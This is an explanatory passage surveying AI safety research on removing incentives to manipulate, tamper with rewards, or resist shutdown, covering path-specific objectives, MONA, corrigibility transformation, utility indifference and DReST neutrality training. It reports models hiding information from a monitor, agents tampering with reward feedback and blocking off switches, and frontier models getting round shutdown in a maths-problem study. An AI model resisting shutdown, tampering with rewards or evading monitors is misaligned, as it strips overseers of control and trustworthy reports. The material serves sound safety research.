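An ordinary agent barges, takes the short path and earns 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and assumes it won't change. The short path is worthless while the person is standing there, so this agent takes the long path and earns 1. The researchers also calculated a score closer to what a designer might want by subtracting 11 for barging, without telling either agent. On this measure, the ordinary agent scores −1 and the path-specific agent scores 1.

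Farquhar and colleagues then gave the path-specific agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so that it sometimes barged by accident. Once the person was in the river, the agent took the short path, even though it had not deliberately opened it. Its average reward rose to 1.43, while its score with the penalty was 0.9. They consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, but the objective gives the agent no reason to help the person out of the water.

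Their other experiment used a simulated recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike published in 2020. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users who click return more often, and all users become more interested in the types of article they see. Twenty neural networks learn to recommend articles, and every 10 steps the simulation replaces the worst-performing networks with copies of the best. This selection can favour networks that make their users' tastes more predictable.

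The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they considered it fair for a platform to earn loyalty through good service. They changed the score used to select networks but not the simulated users, calculating the score as if preferences had developed by default. The fixed-state version used the users' original preferences. The policy baseline used the preferences that would have resulted from random recommendations, and the state baseline assumed that each user came to like their favourite type of article slightly more at each step.

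Over 100 runs of 2,000 steps, all three versions reduced the drift in preferences compared with ordinary selection, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy was about the same, loyalty changed at about the same rate, and training took less than 15% longer. Preferences still drifted, and even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users always came to like what they saw. An accurate recommender speeds up the drift by showing people more of the same topic, even if it has no incentive to change their tastes.

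The experiment supports the limited claim that removing the incentive removes some of the change in users' preferences. It is weaker evidence of how well the method would work on a real platform, because the researchers could observe every user's preferences exactly and knew the rule by which those preferences changed.

### The cost of cutting a whole path

Sometimes an agent has to influence a variable to be of any use. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applied path-specific objectives to two games in which one player can deceive another.

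In their war game, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and can defend or retreat. An attacker sees this choice, but not the defender's strength, and attacks only if the defender retreats. The defender gets 2 points for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. An ordinary agent playing the defender always defends, which deceives the attacker when the agent is weak, and averages 2.9 points. The path-specific agent ignores its effect on the attacker's decision. It retreats when weak, which avoids the deception, and averages 2.8 points, only slightly less than the ordinary agent.

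In the other game, a player sees a hidden number and sends a signal to a partner, who bets on the number. The player's score depends on its signal only through the partner's bet. It usually scores when the bet is right, but occasionally it can score more by misleading the partner. Once the researchers cut the path from the signal to the bet, every signal was equally good, so the player learned nothing. An alternative method, which checked policies for deception and rejected only the deceptive ones, produced an honest player in both games. It needed a safe policy to start from and a test of every possible situation, and such a test would be hard in a larger problem.

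A recommender has a similar problem. If a user's understanding of a subject counts as delicate, a path-specific objective gives the recommender no more credit for teaching the user than for misleading them.

### The same pattern in other proposals

Several other proposals score actions as if some variable were beyond the agent's influence. They differ in which variable they treat this way and what value they give it.

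| Proposal | Protected variable | Value used in scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Current-reward-function optimization | The agent's reward function | Its present form |
| Counterfactual reward functions | The agent's reward function | What it would have become under a safe policy |
| Decoupled approval | Tampering with feedback | The result of a separately chosen action |
| Ignoring a channel | Any chosen variable | The result of a separate draw from the agent's own policy |
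| Counterfactual planning | For example, a signal from an input terminal | Its present value |

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates current-reward-function optimization with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent passes the user, the reward function changes to the correct one. The agent can also change the rewards by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary agent sets the rewards for both rocks and diamonds to +1 and collects everything.

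If the agent instead evaluates all future states by its current reward function, it gains nothing directly from changing that function. But the function still affects what the agent will do later. An agent that takes this into account avoids the user, keeps the mistaken reward function and gathers rocks. The agent behaves as intended only if it also plans as if it would keep pursuing its present goal even if the function changed. It then has no reason to avoid the user, who corrects the function, and it gathers diamonds. Designers therefore also have to cut the paths that run through the agent's own later decisions.

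The result also requires that the reward function have no other effects on the world. For instance, if others can inspect the function, the agent may benefit from changing it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) protect the feedback instead. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It performs one, asks a supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from the rating.

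Suppose the supervisor rates working 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to any rating the agent receives. If the agent requests a rating for the action it performs, it receives 10 for tampering and 1 for working. Now suppose it requests a rating for a separate action and tampers a fraction q of the time. The average rating is then 1 + 10q for working and 10q for tampering, so working is rated 1 point higher however often the agent tampers. The added amounts cancel only because tampering raises every rating equally.

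The researchers tested this in a three-dimensional game in which agents collect apples. The game stores each rating as the distance between two blocks that the agent can move. All the approval-based agents in these results learn by policy gradients.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
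| Approval of the action performed | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Much of the improvement came from replacing long-term rewards with approval of single actions, because an agent that maximizes immediate approval doesn't plan ahead to tamper. Decoupling then reduced tampering from 18% to 6%, and from 26% to 12% with another learning method, Q-learning. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which let it tamper undetected in 46% of episodes. The approval came from a network that had learned from untampered rewards, so human supervisors would probably give less reliable ratings.

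### Ignoring the agent's own effect on a button

Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalized an idea of Chris Olah's that uses the agent's own policy as the default. The agent draws an action A from its policy d, and A determines the protected variable B. It then evaluates a second action A′, drawn from a policy d′, as if B had already been settled by A:

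v(d′) = E[U under A′, with B as it would be under A]

A policy is optimal if no other policy scores higher when the agent's own policy supplies the default.

Taylor applies this to an agent with a shutdown button. The agent can shut down immediately, press the button and then shut down, make 10 paperclips (in which case a human presses the button), or destroy the button and make 9. If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility is the number of paperclips. If someone does, its utility is 10 for shutting down immediately, 5 for pressing the button first, and 0 for making paperclips.

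An ordinary agent destroys the button and scores 9. If p is the probability that the human presses the button, an agent that ignores its effect on the button scores 10p for shutting down and 10(1 − p) for making 10 paperclips. It can't settle on either choice. If it always shuts down, the human doesn't press the button, so making paperclips scores higher. If it always makes paperclips, the human presses the button, so shutting down scores higher. The only solution is to do each half the time, which makes p equal to 0.5.

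This agent leaves the button alone, but it shuts down when nobody presses the button and makes paperclips when somebody does. Its real utility is therefore always 0, although its score is 5. The designers can avoid the circularity by choosing the default themselves. If they choose shutting down, the agent treats the button as unpressed, makes 10 paperclips and lets the human press the button.

A comment on Taylor's post raises a different problem. In its example, an agent sees a coin toss and then makes either a paperclip or a staple, and someone presses a button if and only if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 2 if it isn't, and anything else is worth nothing. The best policy is to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, for an average of 2.5. But Taylor's objective draws the button's value independently of the coin the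 agent saw, so the agent always makes paperclips and averages 1.5.

Another reader replied that this was the desired behavior, because the coin matters only through the button. The first commenter wanted an agent that could notice signs of an approaching shutdown and limit the damage, without trying to influence the shutdown. Farquhar and colleagues' version allows this, since it predicts the protected variable from the state the agent currently observes. If that state included the coin, the agent would use it. So a designer who wants the agent to keep using its forecasts has to hold the variable at the value predicted from the evidence, not at an average over all the cases that might have occurred.

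### Planning in an edited world

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent designed to keep its knowledge separate from its aims. The agent learns a model of the real world, and its designers specify how to turn that model into a "planning world" that leaves out certain effects. The agent works out the best action in the planning world and performs it in the real one.

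Holtman's main example is an agent with an input terminal through which people can correct its reward function, which at first rewards paperclips. The agent can make 10 paperclips, or it can use the terminal to enter a new function that gives 10^10000 points at every step. If the agent plans with an accurate model, it will enter the new function, and it would fight for the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning. In the planning world, the current function determines all future rewards, whatever anyone enters later, so the agent gains nothing by taking over the terminal and makes paperclips. When people do enter a correction, the agent builds a new planning world around it and pursues the corrected goal.

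This is the fixed-state method applied to a long series of decisions. Holtman also points out that the method doesn't protect the terminal itself. The agent is indifferent to the terminal's signal, but it could still use the terminal's metal to make paperclips. Holtman proposes putting the terminal far from the factory and supplying cheaper scrap metal nearby, which works only if the agent's model reflects these facts accurately.

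The edits can also make the agent mispredict how real people will behave. The agent plans in a world where the terminal has no effect on its goal, and if it models human behavior accurately, it may predict how people would react to this. In simulations that Holtman reports, the people in the planning world attacked the agent because they had no working terminal. The agent then prepares for a conflict that the real people have no reason to start, because their terminal works.

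### Applications to language models

A language model that works on a task in several steps can use an early step to make a later one easier to score well on. Listing every variable it might influence in this way is hard. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) therefore removes the incentive to influence any later state or reward. Its method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. Any long-term planning that the training encourages therefore has to come from the overseer's judgment.

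The researchers tested this on Gemini 1.5 Flash with two tasks of two steps each. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Its reward depended on whether the tests were correct and whether the program passed them, but not on how much the tests covered. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. With MONA, it received a lower measured reward but wrote much better programs, as judged by separate, high-quality tests.

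The other task had a protected variable much like the bank's. The model assessed loan applications in which the applicant's nationality affected how the loan performed, while a monitor checked the model's notes for references to nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its notes from the monitor and then use it in the final decision. The model did not learn to do this under MONA, because the step that wrote the notes was not rewarded for making the later decision more accurate. In this case, removing an incentive to control a later step also kept the protected variable out of the decision.

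The overseer's estimate must come from a prediction, not from what happened, for the same reason that a default value must not depend on the action. When the researchers let approval depend on outcomes, the model could again learn to exploit its reward over several steps. MONA also leaves an incentive to mislead the overseer within a single step, and it gives up any good strategy that the overseer can't recognize as good. The researchers do not recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think the risks it addresses are still limited.

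*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a way to protect developers' ability to change an agent's goal or shut it down. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to prevent such updates, because the goal is less likely to be achieved if the agent stops pursuing it. The method first lets the agent reject updates without penalty. Then, whether the agent accepts or rejects an update, it receives the reward it would expect from rejecting, plus a small bonus if it accepts.

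Suppose an agent gets 10 points for reaching a target but has a 50% chance of receiving a shutdown request on the way. It can disable the requests by pressing a button, which loses it 1 point. With a bonus of 0.1, its options are worth the following amounts.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, reject requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
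| Press the button, reject requests | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button, accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now goes directly to the target and accepts a shutdown if asked. Hudson proves that this works for any goal that does not include its own preservation as an end in itself. But if pressing the button had no downside for the agent, it would be indifferent between pressing it and leaving it alone, so developers have to make sure that interfering with updates always has some downside for the agent.

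Hudson's agents behaved as intended in grid worlds. When the prompt described the transformed goal, language models disguised their written reasoning far less often to avoid a monitor that could have them shut down. This shows that the models can follow such a goal when it is in the prompt, but developers would still have to find out whether training could give a model that goal.

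## Influence that remains when the incentive is gone

Scoring a recommender as if it could not change opinions removes its incentive to change them. But people still see the posts it recommends, and those may change what they think. Armstrong and Gorman argued in 2021 that this remaining influence can amount to the manipulation the designers wanted to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation in their method.

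### Two models that fit the same data

Armstrong and Gorman give the example of a mobile game whose company sells weapons to players. The matchmaking system can raise sales by pairing a new player with a stronger one who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, concludes that the weapon made the difference, and buys it. A US patent application published in 2016 describes this kind of matchmaking.

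Suppose a $2 longsword and a $10 mace are equally good, and new players know this. A player who loses to an opponent with a mace comes to rank the mace above the longsword, and also learns something about fighting with a mace by watching one in use. The designers are happy for players to gain skill but want to protect how they rank the weapons, so they tell the system to choose the opponent who leads to the highest predicted spending, calculated as if the player's ranking had stayed the same.

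This works if the expensive weapon is just a flashier sword. Players then learn sword fighting from either opponent, so only the change in ranking can explain why they spend more after losing to the flashier sword. If the ranking stays fixed, predicted spending is $2 with either opponent, and the system gains nothing by choosing the flashier sword.

With the mace, ranking and skill always change together. The system has to predict what a player with the new skill and the old ranking would buy, but its data include no such player. Two models fit those data. In model A, players buy the weapon they rank highest, or the cheaper one if there is a tie. In model B, they buy the weapon they have learned to use.

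| Case | Ranking | Skill | Actual spending | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost to a longsword | Original | Sword | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| Lost to a mace | Changed | Mace | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Lost to a mace, ranking held fixed | Original | Mace | Never observed | $2 | $10 |

If the system has learned model B, it keeps sending new players against opponents with maces. Their rankings change exactly as they did before the designers altered the objective.

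There are many models between these two. Let r be 1 if the player's ranking has changed and 0 otherwise, and let k be 1 if the player has learned to use a mace and 0 otherwise. For any α between 0 and 1, the formula

spending = 2 + 8[αr + (1 − α)k]

fits the data perfectly, because r and k are always equal. With the ranking held fixed, r is 0, and the predicted spending after a loss to a mace is 2 + 8(1 − α). This is more than $2 unless α is exactly 1, so every model except A favours the mace. More data of the same kind would not help, and neither would a better learning algorithm, because all these models already make perfect predictions. As with redundant encodings of race, skill carries the information that the designers tried to take out.

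In practice, a few players might keep their original ranking after losing to a mace, but they could be very unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace because it looks good. Suppose 20 players out of 10,000 keep their ranking, and 12 of them buy the mace for its looks while the other 8 buy the longsword. The 20 players spend an average of $6.80. The system would use this figure for everybody and keep choosing maces.

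Designers could test the two models against each other, for example by teaching some players to use a mace in a practice mode, without a defeat that might change their ranking. If those players still bought longswords, model B would be wrong. But the designers would first have to realize that skill was a proxy for ranking, and a real player has many other characteristics that could also be proxies.

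### Side effects that look like manipulation

Everitt replied that he and his co-authors agreed an agent might influence a variable without having an incentive to control it. The agent could change the variable as a side effect of pursuing its goal, without using it as an instrument. To make this clearer, they renamed their concept from "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive". By their definition, a system that has learned model B changes players' rankings only as a side effect, because it would choose the same opponent if the rankings could not change.

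Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than this. If the protected variable shares information with something the agent is free to influence, the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the protected variable. Whether or not the manipulation is deliberate, the player in the game meets the same opponent, draws the same false conclusion and pays $10.

Holtman's response was to treat skill the same way as the ranking, by calculating predicted spending as if neither had changed. The two opponents then score the same as far as these variables are concerned, so the system has no reason to prefer the mace. But there may be other ways to increase spending. In Holtman's example, an opponent wins the fight and steals all the player's possessions, so the player has to buy replacements. The designers could exclude this effect too, and then look for others.

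Each exclusion makes the system less useful to the company. Once skill is fixed, for example, the system gets no credit for introducing players to a weapon they would enjoy using. If the designers keep adding exclusions, the choice of opponent will eventually have no effect on the score. Holtman notes that choosing opponents at random would then be simpler in practice. He also prefers to say that these methods "suppress" an incentive, because "remove" may suggest that no other route to the same result remains.

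The exchange leaves two problems. The first is an error in the model, which treats an effect of the ranking as an effect of skill. A suitable experiment can correct it. The second would remain even if the model were accurate. If players with mace skills do spend more at any given ranking, the system will choose the mace for that reason, and this will also change the ranking. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the side effect does.

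### When undirected influence is harmless

Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate part of the world stable if actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or even use it as a mallet. Removing the incentive to open the box is enough to keep it closed. Removing the incentive to break a glass vase would not be enough to protect it, because someone could still break it by bumping into it.

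They also draw a comparison with computer security. A program that makes users type "Delete my_repo" before it erases their work protects them from accidents, but not from an attacker, who can type the same words. Path-specific objectives suit variables with this kind of protection, because they stop the agent from acting like an attacker but rely on the variable itself to withstand accidents.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a person's political beliefs might be fairly stable because most people can think critically and already face influences from many directions. The experiment on X's feed partly supports this, since the algorithm changed users' views on current political news but had no detectable effect on their partisanship. A user's party loyalty may therefore be more stable than their opinions on current news.

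Stability can also depend on how hard the agent optimizes. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case in which the content that a user finds most interesting, given their present views, is also the content that would radicalize them. To see how this plays out, suppose each post has a click score, calculated with opinions held fixed, and an effect on opinions. Both are normally distributed across posts, and the correlation between them is ρ. If a recommender picks the post with the highest score out of N posts, the expected effect on opinions is

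ρ × (expected score of the best of N posts)

with both quantities measured in standard deviations from the average post.

| Posts searched | Score of the best post | Effect on opinions if ρ = 0.3 | Effect on opinions if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.46 | 0 |

The score doesn't reward changing opinions, yet a more powerful search changes them more, and always in the same direction. A designer who tests a weak recommender may find small side effects and wrongly conclude that opinions are stable. The result holds at every level of optimization only when the correlation is zero.

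A single example can prove that something is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues say that stability seems hard to prove. Stability depends on the facts of each case and comes in degrees. They find it more reasonable to assume stability for things that designers can isolate from the agent's ordinary work, such as the code that implements a reward function.

### Measuring impact

If an agent can influence a variable without an incentive to control it, designers need another concept to describe the influence. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, supplies one. This doctoral thesis contains an extended version of the earlier work with Everitt, now titled *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*. It defines an impact incentive by comparing an agent with a baseline policy, such as a recommender that shows only inert posts. There is an impact incentive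 on a variable W if every optimal policy π satisfies

E[δ(W under π, W under the baseline)] > c

where δ measures the distance between two values of W, and c is a threshold above zero. The definition covers instruments and side effects alike, because it asks only whether optimal behaviour makes a difference to W.

The graphical test for an impact incentive is easier to meet than the test for an instrumental control incentive, which requires a path from the decision through the variable to the utility. An impact incentive is possible whenever the decision can affect both the variable and the utility, even if the variable has no effect on the utility. In the mobile game, the choice of opponent affects both the player's ranking and the predicted spending, so an impact incentive remains possible after the designers hold the ranking fixed.

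An instrumental control incentive can disappear if we treat only part of a system as the agent, as the actor and critic example showed. Carey finds the same weakness in Q-learning, which estimates the total reward to expect after each action and then takes the action with the highest estimate. The concept of an impact incentive also helps with this weakness, because an impact incentive on the future state of the world is possible whether the agent is the whole system or only the part that picks the highest estimate.

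In the two-day example, the part that picks the post with the highest estimate needs no information about opinions, but the inflammatory post has the highest estimate only because it hardens opinions. Carey points out that such a harmful side effect may be finely tuned to the agent's objective. This supports Armstrong's claim that an agent can act as if it were manipulating a variable that it formally has no incentive to control.

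To limit side effects, designers can add a penalty, called an impact measure, for moving the variable away from its baseline. Suppose users click an inflammatory post with probability 0.6 and a calm one with probability 0.5, and the inflammatory post has an even chance of hardening their opinions. A recommender with a path-specific objective chooses the inflammatory post, because it gets more clicks even if opinions stay fixed. With a penalty of λ for hardened opinions, the inflammatory post is worth 0.6 − 0.5λ, so the recommender chooses the calm post if λ is greater than 0.2.

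However, the penalty makes the agent's score depend on the user's opinions, which brings back the instrumental control incentive. For example, if the baseline is what the user believed when they signed up, and they later change their mind after talking to a neighbour, the recommender can raise its score by steering them back. Carey therefore recommends a path-specific objective if users should be free to develop new interests and the designers object only to deliberate manipulation. An impact measure is better if the designers know how the variable ought to behave and want the system to defend it, for example by suppressing posts from extremists trying to recruit its users.

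An impact measure also requires an estimate of what each user would have believed under the baseline, which nobody can observe. Carey suggests comparing distributions of opinion instead. A platform could randomly assign some users to the baseline and measure how much the distribution of their opinions differs from that of other users. This requires only an ordinary experiment, but it can miss large changes in individuals. If a platform had equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing users, and its feed converted every user to the other side, the two distributions would be identical.

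### An agent indifferent to its off switch

An agent should also be able to predict whether people will switch it off, but it should not try to control whether they do. A delivery robot that expects people to switch it off at noon should put its parcels somewhere safe before then. It should not block the switch to gain more time or press the switch itself to avoid work.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarizes four demands that Soares and co-authors made of such an agent in 2015. The agent should tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off. It should not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break, and it should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

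One approach, which Armstrong proposed and Soares and co-authors analysed, is utility indifference. The designers start with a normal utility function, U_N, which applies if nobody presses the switch, and a shutdown utility function, U_S, which applies if somebody does. They then add a compensation term f(a) that depends on the agent's earlier action a:

U = U_N if nobody presses the switch

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody presses it

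f(a) = E[U_N | a, not pressed] − E[U_S | a, pressed]

Write N for the first expectation in the last line, S for the second, and p for the probability that somebody presses the switch. The expected utility of the action is then

(1 − p)N + p(S + N − S) = N

The probability p has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by raising or lowering it. The table applies this to the robot. Blocking the switch and pressing it both take time away from deliveries.

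| Action | N | S | p | Expected utility without compensation | With compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10 | 1 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 10 |
| Block the switch | 9 | 1 | 0.01 | 8.9 | 9 |
| Press the switch | 9 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.1 | 9 |
| Secure the parcels first | 9.5 | 6 | 0.4 | 8.1 | 9.5 |

Without compensation, the robot blocks the switch. Simply increasing the reward for stopping would not solve the problem. If stopping were worth 20 instead of 1, the robot's best option would be to press the switch itself. With compensation, it continues its deliveries and leaves the switch alone.

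Unfortunately, the robot also leaves the parcels in the street. Securing them would raise S from 1 to 6, but the compensation makes a shutdown worth N on average whatever S is, so this gain doesn't affect the robot's choice. Only the effect on N does, and securing the parcels would lower N by half a point. The robot therefore acts as if there were no chance of a shutdown, even though it correctly predicts a 40% chance of one.

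For the same reason, the robot has no motive to keep the switch working. Suppose the switch is broken and the robot would lose 0.1 points by repairing it. The repair would raise p from 0 to 0.4, which doesn't affect the robot's choice, and lower N from 10 to 9.9, so the robot doesn't do it. If it could deliver slightly more by using the switch's battery, it would take the battery. Utility indifference therefore fails the third of the four demands. It provides safety only if the switch is stable, meaning that the robot is unlikely to damage it during its ordinary work.

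Another problem arises if pressing the switch is correlated with the outcome. Suppose that half of the robot's days are good, with 14 deliveries, and half are bad, with 6, for an average of 10. If the robot presses its own switch on every bad day, the switch goes unpressed only on good days. N rises to 14, and so does the robot's expected utility, because the compensation on bad days is based on good days. The robot, which was supposed to be indifferent to the switch, therefore has an incentive to shut itself down half the time.

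Armstrong's remedy for this kind of problem is to base the comparison on a random event that is independent of everything the agent does. For example, the designers could make the switch's signal fail on rare, randomly chosen occasions. They would then set the compensation by what the robot achieves on days when somebody presses the switch but the signal fails. If the robot presses the switch on all its bad days, those days are worth 6, and its average is (14 + 6)/2 = 10, the same as before. The robot therefore gains nothing by pressing the switch on those days, although it still has no reason to repair the switch. The remedy also works only because the designers chose the random event themselves, and they can't do the same with a player's ranking of weapons.

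### No preference about how long to run

A theorem that Thornley proved in 2024 suggests that it is difficult to avoid compensation terms by finding a goal that happens to make an agent leave its switch alone. In the theorem's setting, as Thorstad describes it, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. Given six assumptions about the agent's preferences and planning, it will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

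The theorem allows for an agent with no preference either way. Thornley (2025) therefore proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens from the start of the agent's run to its shutdown. A POST agent may prefer making nine deliveries before a noon shutdown to making eight, but it has no preference between any run that ends at noon and any run that ends in the evening.

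Having no preference is different from being indifferent, because a small bonus to one option is enough to end indifference. An agent that is indifferent between making eight deliveries by noon and ten by evening will choose the evening if it can make eleven by then. A POST agent prefers eleven evening deliveries to ten, but still has no preference between eleven by evening and eight by noon.

Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies a property called Neutrality+. The agent maximizes expected utility but ignores the probability distribution over the lengths of its trajectories. One way to write this is to give each length l a fixed weight w(l) and score an action as

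Σ w(l) · E[U | a, length l]

An ordinary agent would use the actual probability of each length, and its action may change that probability. In the following example, the robot stops either at noon or in the evening, and the neutral robot gives each stopping time a weight of one half.

| Action | Value if it stops at noon | Value if it stops in the evening | Chance of stopping at noon | Ordinary score | Neutral score |
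|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 4 | 10 | 50% | 7 | 7 |
| Block the switch | 3 | 9 | 10% | 8.4 | 6 |
| Secure the parcels first | 7 | 9.5 | 50% | 8.25 | 8.25 |

The ordinary robot blocks the switch. Unlike the utility-indifferent robot, the neutral robot secures its parcels, because its score still depends on what happens if it stops early. The neutral robot comes closer to planning for shutdown without trying to influence it.

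But the neutral robot's preparations don't depend on how likely a shutdown is. If the chance of stopping at noon were only 1%, carrying on would be worth 9.94 on average and securing the parcels about 9.48, yet the neutral robot would still secure them. It also would not repair a broken switch, because the repair would lower the value it achieves at both lengths and its only benefit would be to change how likely each length is. Designers who want the robot to maintain its own switch have to give it a separate reason.

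### Training agents to be neutral

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) developed a reward called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories) for training such agents. The agent plays a series of short episodes that look the same to it. In each episode it earns an ordinary reward, such as for collecting coins, but DReST reduces that reward if the agent chose a trajectory of the same length earlier in the series.

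Suppose there are two trajectory lengths, the best possible ordinary reward is 1 at either length, and each earlier choice of the same length multiplies the reward by 0.9. Over ten episodes, an agent that always picks the longer trajectory earns about 6.5. An agent that picks at random, with equal probabilities, earns about 8.0 on average. It can't do better by alternating between lengths, because it can't tell which episode it is in. So the agent learns to choose the length at random and to collect as many coins as it can at the length it chose.

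The researchers measure neutrality and usefulness separately. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of episode length, −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l). With two lengths, an even split gives 1 bit and a 90–10 split gives about 0.47 bits. Usefulness is the share of available coins the agent collects at each length, averaged over the lengths it chooses. The first experiments used small grid worlds in which a button delays the end of the episode. The agents learned each situation separately, so these experiments could not test whether they would behave the same way in new ones.

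Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They trained networks on grid worlds with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on unseen grids. According to their summary, the DReST agents were 11% more useful than ordinary agents with PPO and 18% more useful with A2C. The researchers also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and then gave them a new kind of choice in which they could accept a loss to influence when a shutdown would occur.

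| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing it was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

Cullen and colleagues call this early evidence that DReST could help with more advanced agents. The second row is encouraging, especially since the models had not trained on choices of this kind. But a fully neutral agent would never give anything up to influence its shutdown, so the target for the first row is zero. If an agent faced ten such choices and had a 30% chance of interfering each time, it would leave the switch alone in all ten only about 3% of the time. Developers could nearly eliminate the problem in these tests by making the model always take its most likely option, but deployed language models often choose at random among likely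 options.

When pressing the delay button uses up nothing the agent values, DReST trains the agent to press it about half the time, because the agent is learning to choose a length at random. Neutrality therefore keeps an agent from resisting shutdown only where resistance uses up time or resources that the agent values. This will often be the case for a robot that has to walk over to a switch, but may be less so for a program that can prevent its own shutdown by changing one line in a file it was already editing.

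### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that the measure of usefulness does not reflect a large loss of performance. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or extend the run and collect two. An ordinary agent always extends the run and gets two coins, while a neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 1.5. The neutral agent still gets the maximum score for usefulness because it collects every coin available at each length. If the longer run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5 and still have a perfect score.

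Thorstad compares the neutral agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. Either you will go to jail or you won't, and in both cases you will be richer if you haven't paid, so you shouldn't pay. The argument assumes that your decision can't affect whether you go to jail, just as the neutral agent reasons as if its choices can't affect how long it runs. Cullen and colleagues are aware of the problem and accept that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

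A designer probably can't avoid this loss altogether, because an agent that counts the benefits of running longer has a reason to extend its run by any means, including blocking the switch. The loss is smaller if people decide how long each task should take and the agent only has to make the best use of that time, and larger if the agent has to judge whether a job is worth another hour.

Thorstad also doubts that neutrality is always necessary, because an agent that cares about human interests can treat a shutdown request as evidence that something may be wrong. Suppose that continuing is normally worth 10, stopping is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −1,000. If the agent thinks the chance of a disaster is 0.1%, continuing is worth about 9. If a request from its operators raises that estimate to 5%, continuing is worth −40.5, and the agent prefers to stop. The agent uses the request only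 to improve its forecast, and its ordinary goals then favor stopping. But this works only if the agent shares people's view of what counts as a disaster and believes that its operators know something it doesn't. An agent confident in its own judgment might keep its estimate at 0.1% and continue.

In a study Thorstad discusses, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind also told three leading models how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared. Much of the resistance therefore seems to have come from unclear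 instructions about whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown mattered more. The maths problems involved no serious harm, and more capable models have since replaced all three, so the study is weak evidence either way about an agent with a strong reason to continue.

An agent that stops when asked can still affect the world afterwards. Carey gives the example of a system that has copied itself, so that it still has influence after its operators shut down the original. Carey's thesis models such cases as "shutdown games" and proves that a system will not harm its overseer if the system obeys shutdown instructions and is cautious, and the overseer is vigilant. Making an agent indifferent or neutral about the switch does not make its overseer vigilant, or give the agent a reason to clean up copies it made while working.

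## Guarantees from information-flow security

Taking away an agent's incentive to use or control a variable doesn't stop information about the variable from affecting its decisions. Computer security offers a guarantee about the information itself that holds whatever the agent's goals are. Researchers developed it for military computers that held both secret and public files, and now apply it to agents built on language models.

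### Secret inputs and public outputs

In 1976 Dorothy Denning proposed giving every piece of data a label and putting the labels in order. Information may flow from a lower label to a higher one, but not back. With two labels, public and secret, a program may copy public data into a secret file but not secret data into a public one. Anything a program computes from several inputs gets the join of their labels, which is the lowest label at least as high as each of them.

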